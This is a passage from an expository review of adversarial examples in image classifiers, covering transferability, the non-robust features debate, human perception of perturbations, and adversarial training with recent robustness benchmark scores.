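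Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute these results to similarities in the boundary's shape around different photographs. The shortest perturbation that changes a photograph's label is perpendicular to the nearby boundary, so they collected these perturbations for many photographs and looked for common directions. Most lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of the input space. A random perturbation within the 100 main directions of this subspace changed the labels of nearly 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a fully random perturbation of the same length and 85% for the universal perturbation.

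A network has many universal perturbations. Running the algorithm on the photographs in a different order produced others that were nearly at right angles to the first. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained one network further on photographs altered by ten such perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76% of its labels, compared with 94% before the training. After a second round of this training, the figure was 80%.

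### Transfer in studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find that attacks transfer, but no single success rate describes current networks because the rate depends on the budget, the attack and the pair of networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) conclude that published comparisons may be biased because researchers have lacked a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks.

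*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 2,000 photographs, with a large perturbation budget of 16 steps per pixel value. Perturbations made for adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of other networks more than those made for ordinary networks. This may not conflict with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that transfer is weaker between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, because they changed the training of both networks at once. An adversarially trained network can be a better source of perturbations and also a harder target, and the second effect may have been larger in their experiments. They also found less transfer between wide adversarially trained networks than between narrow ones.

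Transfer can be close to zero. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests eight classifiers for a voting application and reports a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair. The paper emphasises that no classifier had a rate of exactly zero. However, the rate is the share of altered images that the second classifier gets wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the attack, so 0.6% is weak evidence of any shared direction. The classifiers also use older designs, such as ResNet20 and VGG16.

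### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Networks could share weak directions because they learn the same patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for every image. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust.

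An attacker can reverse the means of the weak features in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, so these features are non-robust in this sense. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such features, because they lower the loss on unaltered images just as robust features do.

To test whether real photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

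1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned a target class to every training image. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat received the target "deer".
3. They used projected gradient descent to perturb each image towards its target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. They replaced the image's correct label with the target class.
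5. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered images and wrong labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary test images with correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, with a budget of 3. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
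| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, the labels in the last two rows look wrong. In the last row, a network that relied on the visible content would learn to call cats "deer" and would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The trained network instead labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The pictures labelled "deer" in its training data looked like cats, yet it recognised many real deer, so the perturbations towards "deer" must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of deer.

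### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The version with random labels is weaker evidence, because a perturbation can also strengthen a robust feature slightly. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label, but the attack raises it by 0.1 on average in images labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on average in those labelled "dog". A network could learn from that small difference and then recognise real cats. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimates that robust features can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the version with random labels.

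Leakage can't explain the result with shifted labels. In a two-class version where every cat is labeled "dog", the attack moves a cat's robust feature from 1 to 0.9, while real dogs have −1. A network that learned from this feature would associate positive values with "dog", so it would do worse on the test images.

Eric Wallace raised a different objection, that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying the old one's weights. It could copy which features the old network uses, but this would produce good accuracy on unaltered images only if those features predict the class. Copying would therefore explain how the information reaches the new network without changing the main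 conclusion.

### Whether shared features explain transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn some of the same ones, and a perturbation that changes these shared features will fool all of those networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on images that they had perturbed to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled with the next class. The designs that then classified ordinary test images most accurately were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training. This result connects the transfer of adversarial examples to what the networks learn, although the test is modest because it covers only five designs.

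Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until both images produced nearly the same output in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the changed image the training image's label. Its other patterns were unrelated to that label, so they were useless for training. A network given only ordinary training on these images reached 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 48.2% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, accuracy was 87.7% without an attack and 0.8% under attack.

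The same training method thus placed the boundary much further from the test images when the training images contained different patterns. The data isn't solely responsible, because the selection of which patterns to keep depended on an adversarially trained network and could not have come from the original photographs alone. Engstrom and colleagues accept that other causes contribute, including the architecture, which may determine which non-robust features a network can learn.

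### Weak directions that belong to one network

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that almost never transfer. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to attack, and ten more from different random weights. He then changed each image to minimise the attacked network's loss for the target class plus the other ten networks' average loss for the original class. The changed images fool the first network, but the other ten still classify them correctly.

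He tested these examples on another newly trained ResNet18 and counted only cases where it returned the target class. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images returned the correct class for an unaltered test image, and how often it returned the next class in the list, which is the answer it would give if it had learned from the visible content of its training images.

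| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | After relabelling: correct class | After relabelling: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations contained no pattern that helped a new network recognise real photographs, so the network learned from the visible content. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs because they exploit one classifier's errors rather than properties of the data.

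Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug in a network would not make it robust. They also see the result as support for their account of transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer were also useless for training. The table supports both points.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports that networks trained on shifted labels rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible content. Nakkiran's replication with ordinary attacks supports this only with the ℓ2 budget, where the non-robust features led by 33.2% to 27.3%. With the ℓ∞ budget, the visible content led by 40.4% to 23.7%. The kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on how the perturbation was made.

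### Why both kinds of attack succeed

The same network can have both highly transferable and almost untransferable adversarial examples, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two networks have flat boundaries 0.5 away from an image, and the attacker can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to 2.5, as in Nakkiran's experiment. Moving the full 2.5 along the first network's gradient takes the image five times as far as necessary to reach that network's boundary. If a step of length 1 along that gradient moves the image 0.2 along the second network's gradient, the full perturbation moves it 0.5 in that direction, just enough to reach the second boundary. If the gradients were unrelated, it would typically move only 2.5/55, or about 0.05.

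The attacker can also remove the part that the two gradients share. The remaining change is √(1 − 0.2²), or 98%, as effective against the first network and has no effect on the second. Two gradients can be similar enough for attacks to transfer and still allow an almost full-strength attack in directions that only one network is sensitive to. Real boundaries curve, and Nakkiran had to avoid fooling ten other networks at once, but his success rates of about 99% show that such directions exist near almost every image.

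Some of these private directions may come from leftover initial weights, and others come from errors in the training labels. Nakkiran created all-black and all-white images, added slight noise to every pixel, and reversed 10% of the labels. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. It then failed on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. It had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels.

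*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one set of weights, from examples that use non-robust features. Both kinds can fool a single network, but testing the examples on other networks, or training a new network on them, can help tell the two apart.

### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation is that a network stores features in overlapping directions. A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to each other. The network can still store more than n features, each with its own direction, if most of them are absent from any given input. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the resulting overlaps, through which one feature slightly activates another.

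*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of only 512 numbers. Suppose a layer of this size stores 1,000 features as directions of length 1, spread as evenly as possible. Two of these directions then typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten features are present at strength 1, their overlaps with an absent feature partly cancel, so it appears to be present at a strength of only about 0.1, which the next layer can easily filter out.

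An attacker can make all the overlaps add up instead. If the attacker changes each of the other 999 features by 0.04, in whichever direction raises the absent feature, the absent feature appears fully present, with a strength of about 1. These false activations can then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit more overlaps and add to the errors. Elhage and colleagues (2022) had already used such overlaps to attack toy models. Their attack shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of an image classifier's fragility it causes.

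Superposition explains transfer only if different networks arrange their features in similar ways. If a second network stored the same 1,000 features with unrelated overlaps, the same 999 changes would typically shift the absent feature by about 0.04 instead of 1. Superposition also requires similar arrangements to explain the relabelling experiment, because a new network could not learn to recognise real deer from small overlaps peculiar to the first network. But if the data led both networks to similar arrangements, the perturbation would activate the "deer" feature in each, and the new network could learn to connect that feature with the label. Superposition would then complement the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, because the shared arrangement would still have to come from the data or the architecture.

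### What the data determine and what chance determines

The data determine which patterns predict the class, and therefore many of the directions in which the boundary is close. The average difference between 3s and 7s is a weak direction for every accurate classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Perturbations also transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, which have in common only the population of digits they were drawn from. The particular sample matters too, since transfer was much stronger between networks trained on the same half. Labelling errors in the sample can also bring the boundary close to images that would otherwise be far from it.

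A network's architecture determines which of the available patterns it can use. This explains why the linear and quadratic classifiers stopped sharing adversarial examples, and it probably explains why universal perturbations transfer best between networks with similar designs. The networks in those transfer tests were all trained on ImageNet, so differences in their data can't be the reason.

A network's weak directions also depend heavily on its random initial weights. Nakkiran's networks had the same design and training images, yet almost every image had a nearby adversarial example that worked on only one of them. The influence of chance may also depend on a network's size. As networks grow, their test error can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) reports that Somepalli and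 colleagues (2022) found that instabilities in the decision boundary are the main cause of double descent. The error usually peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, so the boundary should be least reproducible at about that size.

The boundary is therefore arbitrary in the sense that the correct labels do not require it to pass so close to the images, but its position is not independently random in each network. An ordinary gradient attack changes the input along both the shared directions and those specific to the attacked network, because both contribute to the slope of the loss. The shared part of the change is what fools other networks.

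## Why the altered image still looks like its original class

Perturbations that fool a network usually have only a weak effect on human vision. An attack follows the gradient of the network's loss, which is calculated without reference to how people recognise objects. If a person's judgement changes fastest in directions unrelated to that gradient, the perturbation affects it about as little as random noise does.

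People still see the original class for two reasons. Many perturbations are too faint to notice, and even visible ones usually lack the shapes and parts by which people recognise the other class, so a cat image visibly altered to be classified as a dog still looks like a degraded photograph of a cat.

### Faint changes and visible ones

In the best-known example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the perturbation was smaller than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, so a standard 8-bit image file could not store it. They add that the eye has high resolution only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field. Fine changes further out may not affect what a person sees, whereas a network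 processes the whole image at full resolution.

Visibility also depends on where and how the image changes. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that alters a small patch and chooses its place and content to be inconspicuous. In a test of the attack, 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed pairs of images, each an original and an altered copy. They could pick one image as altered, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered copy 4.2% of the time for this attack and 94.5% of the time for a comparison method.

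The change in an adversarial example doesn't have to be invisible. It only has to cause a mistake, a point that Elsayed and colleagues say is commonly misunderstood. They also observe that the panda perturbation shows no meaningful structure even when magnified enough to see. This suggests that faintness isn't the only reason people ignore such patterns, since otherwise the magnified version should look something like a gibbon.

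### Equal sizes, different effects

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo separated the two reasons in an experiment reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They made perturbations of equal length with an ordinary ResNet50 and with adversarially trained versions. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or insect. The perturbations had an ℓ2 length of up to 30. At that maximum, the root-mean-square change is about 20 steps out of 255 per value, and the perturbation is two and a half times as long as the longest one that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows for a typical ImageNet picture.

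Perturbations from the ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers. Perturbations of length 30 from a network trained to resist changes of up to length 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed the perturbation at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit on length, did not have this effect.

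The perturbations were equally long, so their content must explain most of the difference. People can disregard a large perturbation made for an ordinary network because it doesn't turn the object into anything else they recognise.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave similar results. The attack also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where people chose the target category 55% of the time, and on random static, where they chose it 70% of the time. But the images made from static were often unconvincing for some categories. A person who sees only a vaguely dog-like texture still has to choose one of the nine answers, so a high score doesn't always mean that the image looks like a dog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test with an extra "Cannot tell" button, which helps distinguish recognition from guessing.

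### Why perturbations from robust networks resemble the target class

Adversarial training can change which features an attacker has to alter. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker fools an ordinary classifier by slightly shifting the many weak features. After adversarial training, the classifier's gradient points only along the one strong feature, so the attacker has to reverse that feature's sign. If people also judge by the strong feature, they will notice the change and may see the other class.

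In photographs, the strong feature plausibly corresponds to the outlines and parts of objects. A small perturbation can't remove a dog's muzzle or add a bird's wing, so a network can rely on these features and remain robust. To raise such a network's score for "bird", an attacker has to add something resembling a wing, which takes a larger perturbation.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) gives a geometric version of this argument. When a little random noise of equal strength is added in every direction, the average squared change in a network's score is, to a first approximation, proportional to the squared length of its gradient. If the same noise is limited to off-manifold directions, the change depends only on the off-manifold part of the gradient. So if off-manifold noise produces 1% of the average squared change that noise in every direction does, the off-manifold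 part has a tenth of the gradient's length, and the gradient lies within 6 degrees of the manifold.

The paper proves that, for small noise, a network has low sensitivity to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. A small step along such a gradient leads from one natural-looking picture towards another. Empirical results from Gaziv and colleagues suggest that adversarial training often gives a network this property, and that people often see the target class in the new picture. But perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a second robust network's.

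### Where robust networks and people still disagree

Robust networks share some features with people but don't have the same decision boundaries. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures on which robust ImageNet networks disagree. They adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator, until two networks confidently assigned the same picture to different classes, for example lion and race car. They made 1,008 pictures with four networks and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

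The majority answer among the other nine people predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's answers 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The average over the four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks targeted by a picture always give opposite answers, and exactly one of them matches whichever class a person chooses. The comparison between networks is more informative. In a simulation, a network with human-like boundaries would have matched people about 86% of the time, but none of the four did clearly better than the others.

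Better evidence comes from 17 robust networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of the pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, although 17 networks is a small sample for detecting such a relationship.

The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so these disagreements don't contradict the networks' measured robustness. Adversarial training constrains the boundary only within a small distance of the training images. People can classify many pictures farther away, where a robust network's boundary may be very different from theirs.

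People disagree about how to classify some images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 246 people gave 116,715 usable answers about digit images generated to make networks uncertain or to make them disagree. The researchers used these answers to assemble a dataset of images on which people's answers vary widely. For such images, there may be no single human boundary for a network to match.

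### What people pick up in a glance

Perturbations computed from ordinary networks could still influence people without changing the class people name. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 participants a photograph for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each. The participants then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

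The researchers computed each perturbation from ten networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to transfer. They also put a filter in front of each network that imitated how the eye blurs things away from the centre of view. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 steps, which is easy to see on a screen.

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the perturbation's size and texture, but it no longer lined up with the objects in the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, compared with 57% to 89% for upright ones.

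People also made more mistakes with the upright version than with the upside-down one. This was true of 22 of 35 participants for cats and dogs, and the other two pairs of classes gave similar results. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points in its first experiment, which has the same design and participant numbers and apparently covers the same data.

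People might make more mistakes simply because the perturbation covered useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb an image of an airplane towards "dog", by up to 40 steps, and ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half of the time, so the perturbation must have contained some information about the target class that human vision could pick up.

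Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original class. They suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the first impression, or that people with more time may have other weaknesses that attacks on networks without feedback can't expose. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people misclassified 13.5% of images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with upside-down ones. More time therefore didn't remove the whole difference, though the researchers acknowledge that the upright perturbations may have hidden useful details.

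### Small biases with unlimited time

To test smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like a given class. The copies stayed on the screen until the person answered. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants.

In one of these experiments, both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked participants which copy looked more like a cat, and in others, which looked more like a truck. Participants couldn't use the original class to answer either question, because both copies show an omelette. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain the results either, because it would favour the same copy for both questions.

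In all three experiments, people chose the copy that matched the attack more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points on average. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. In the experiment with two target classes, people chose the matching copy 52% of the time when the changes were at most two steps, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

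If we assume that a perturbation either determines a choice or leaves it to a coin toss, it determined 4% of the people's choices and 71% of the network's. The effect on people is statistically reliable because there were so many participants, but it would be almost impossible to detect in one person looking at a few images.

People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with changes of 16 steps. People can therefore see nothing cat-like in an omelette and still have a slight bias towards "cat". Ilyas and colleagues found that networks use predictive patterns that people don't notice, and these experiments suggest that human vision is at least slightly sensitive to some of them. But the visible object almost always outweighs such patterns when people classify an image.

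Shape seems to matter for these small effects too. In another experiment, people chose between an image perturbed using a convolutional network and one perturbed using a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of an image directly. They more often judged the self-attention network's image to be closer to the target class. Its perturbations contained more edges, and the difference in edge strength weakly predicted which image people chose.

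### Guessing the network's answer

People may be able to work out a network's answer even when they see something else in the image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people tried to guess the label a network had given an image. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns or static that a network confidently classifies as a familiar object. One experiment used handwritten digits with altered pixels, and people had to pick the network's wrong answer from the nine other digits.

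Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a participant agreed with the network. The table compares the two measures.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
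| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant needed to match the network's label only twice to count as above chance, and half of the participants with exactly one match also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images.

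Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from simple features such as colour. For an image with a bright orange curve that a network labelled "volcano", they offered the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have that feature. Across ten images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar ones; guessing would give 25%. For images resembling static that they generated with a gradient attack, agreement was no better than chance.

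People can thus use visible clues to rule out some labels, but this is very different from seeing the object that the network's label names. For altered digits, the case closest to an ordinary adversarial example, average agreement was less than 5 percentage points above chance, even though participants knew the obvious answer was wrong.

Zhou and Firestone found that people's guesses matched the network's answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, for photographs with a small altered patch in one corner. The altered pixels sometimes looked like a miniature version of the target object, and people can guess the network's answer more easily when a perturbation contains recognisable shapes.

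### When a small change alters the true class

Researchers limit the size of perturbations to keep the image's true class the same, but the norms they use measure only how much pixel values change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm left the goldfinch easy to recognise.

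Gaziv and colleagues chose their limit of 30 because people can still recognise photographs after random changes of that length. If both studies measured length on the same scale, a change of that length is more than large enough to replace the main object, so it is unsurprising that some perturbations within the limit change what people see. Robust networks can produce such perturbations automatically from many starting pictures, which is the more notable finding.

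A classifier can also be too insensitive. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) described altered inputs whose true class changes while the network's response stays the same, and called them invariance adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues made such examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, they searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it, keeping the change within a fixed limit. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of human labellers agreed on the new digit.

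With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an automatic version of this attack changed the label people gave to 21% of the digits. With a budget of 0.4, it succeeded for 37%, and alterations made by hand succeeded for 88%. One network had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change within 0.4 could alter its correct answer. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, but the network was wrong to keep its original answer when the alteration had changed the label people gave.

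These results also show that separation between the classes in a dataset does not guarantee that the true class stays the same throughout the space around each example. According to measurements by Yang and colleagues, a boundary could stay more than 0.3 away from every MNIST training digit, yet people can see a different digit after a change of 0.3.

A distance measure that always put two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes could avoid this problem. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. With one labelled example per class, the measure would be enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the class of the nearest example.

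The same problem affects the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack to alter images by up to 8/255 and fool their most robust network, then asked people to classify the images in a small study. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the benchmark.

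The network scored 74%. If the 10% estimate applies to the whole test set and the network misclassified all of those images, they account for more than a third of its errors. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. But the study was small, so the exact share is uncertain.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a classifier that combines several resolutions of an image. Some successful attacks within 8/255 also changed what people saw, for example by making a house look like a road. The evidence is informal. An audience looked at two altered images, chose from a short list of classes, and consistently gave the same wrong answers as the classifier.

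The attacks in both studies targeted classifiers designed to be robust. An attack on an ordinary network usually succeeds with a much smaller change, and even when the change is larger, people rarely see the other class in it. An attack within the budget therefore becomes more likely to change the true class as networks become more robust, because the attacker has to change more of what people use to recognise the object.

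## What changes when networks are trained on altered images

If decision boundaries run close to images because nearby inputs are unlabelled, labelling those inputs should push the boundaries away. Adversarial training does this by adding altered copies of the training images, each with the same label as the original. Finer labels and smaller initial weights also widen the margin between images and boundaries in simplified settings, but most networks on robustness leaderboards got their scores through adversarial training.

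Nobody can label every slightly altered copy of an image. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 8 steps in either direction, the image has up to about 10^3,780 altered copies. Picking copies at random hardly helps, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they trained with random noise. Adversarial training instead uses the copy on which the current network does worst.

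### One training step

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. The inner maximum is an attack, a search for the permitted perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training applied to this worst-case loss.

With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one step works roughly like this:

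1. Take 2,048 labelled images.
2. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image from a random starting point, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the altered images fixed, give them their original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient and discard the altered images.

Each time an image comes up again in training, the attack starts over because the decision boundary has moved. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They used a modified loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on altered and unaltered images.

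Step 3 holds the perturbation δ fixed, even though it depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, if δ is the single worst permitted perturbation, the gradient computed this way is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Real attacks only approximate the worst perturbation, but Mądry and colleagues found that attacks from many starting points end at similar losses, which suggests that the approximation is usually good.

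Faster versions replace the ten attack steps with one, but this sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and loses its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its fast method failed in half of all runs until the researchers added a safeguard. With the safeguard, four runs of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 all succeeded, with an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack.

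### What happens to a tilted line

A two-point example shows how training on altered copies moves a boundary. The positive example is at (1, 0), the negative one is at (−1, 0), and the classifier starts with weights (1, 10), which give a margin of 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent never changes the second weight, because the second coordinate is zero in both examples.

Adversarial training first moves each example an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 in the worst direction. The positive example moves to about (0.95, −0.50), where its score is −4.0 instead of 1. Its second coordinate is no longer zero, so the second weight gets a gradient. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (1.93, 9.51) and doubles the margin to 0.2. After five steps the margin is 0.5. Ordinary training at the same learning rate takes about 320 steps to reach that margin, because it can only increase the first weight.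 When examples are moved by 0.9 instead, adversarial training reaches a margin of 0.9 in 13 steps, while ordinary training takes about 930 million.

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. Let γ be the widest possible margin and α the largest ℓ2 change the attacker can make, with α smaller than γ. Adversarial training by gradient descent reaches a margin of at least α in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − α). Without the altered examples, the number of steps can grow exponentially in 1/(γ − α).

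The formula for the worst-case loss explains the difference. With the logistic loss and q = y(w · x), an attacker with budget α turns the loss ln(1 + e^(−q)) into

ln(1 + e^(−q + α‖w‖)).

In ordinary training, making w longer lowers the loss of every correctly classified example, however close it is to the boundary. When training on altered images, it lowers the loss only if the example's margin, q/‖w‖, is greater than α. If the margin is smaller, gradient descent has to change the direction of w, which moves the boundary. Once every margin exceeds α, making w longer lowers the loss of every example again, which is why the theorem guarantees a margin of α and not the maximum, γ.

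Charles and colleagues also proved that correctly labelling altered examples is not enough by itself to produce a large margin quickly. If training can select any linear classifier that correctly labels the original examples and all the altered ones so far, the margin can, in the worst case, stay tiny for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension, even with only two original examples. Each round rules out boundaries tilted in roughly one direction, but in a high-dimensional space the boundary can tilt in exponentially many others. Gradient descent avoids this because each update reduces the weights that the attack exploited.

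These theorems cover only linear classifiers and data that a linear classifier can separate. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Paiton and colleagues, for example, measured flatter and more distant boundaries after adversarial training.

### Scores in May 2026

An early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 87.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack. By 2023, a network by Peng and colleagues had reached 71.07% under attack, though it has since dropped to fourth place. The table shows the most robust network for each benchmark in Croce and colleagues' tables as of 22 May 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

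| Benchmark | Budget | Most robust network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinary networks in the same tables have an accuracy of 0% under attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

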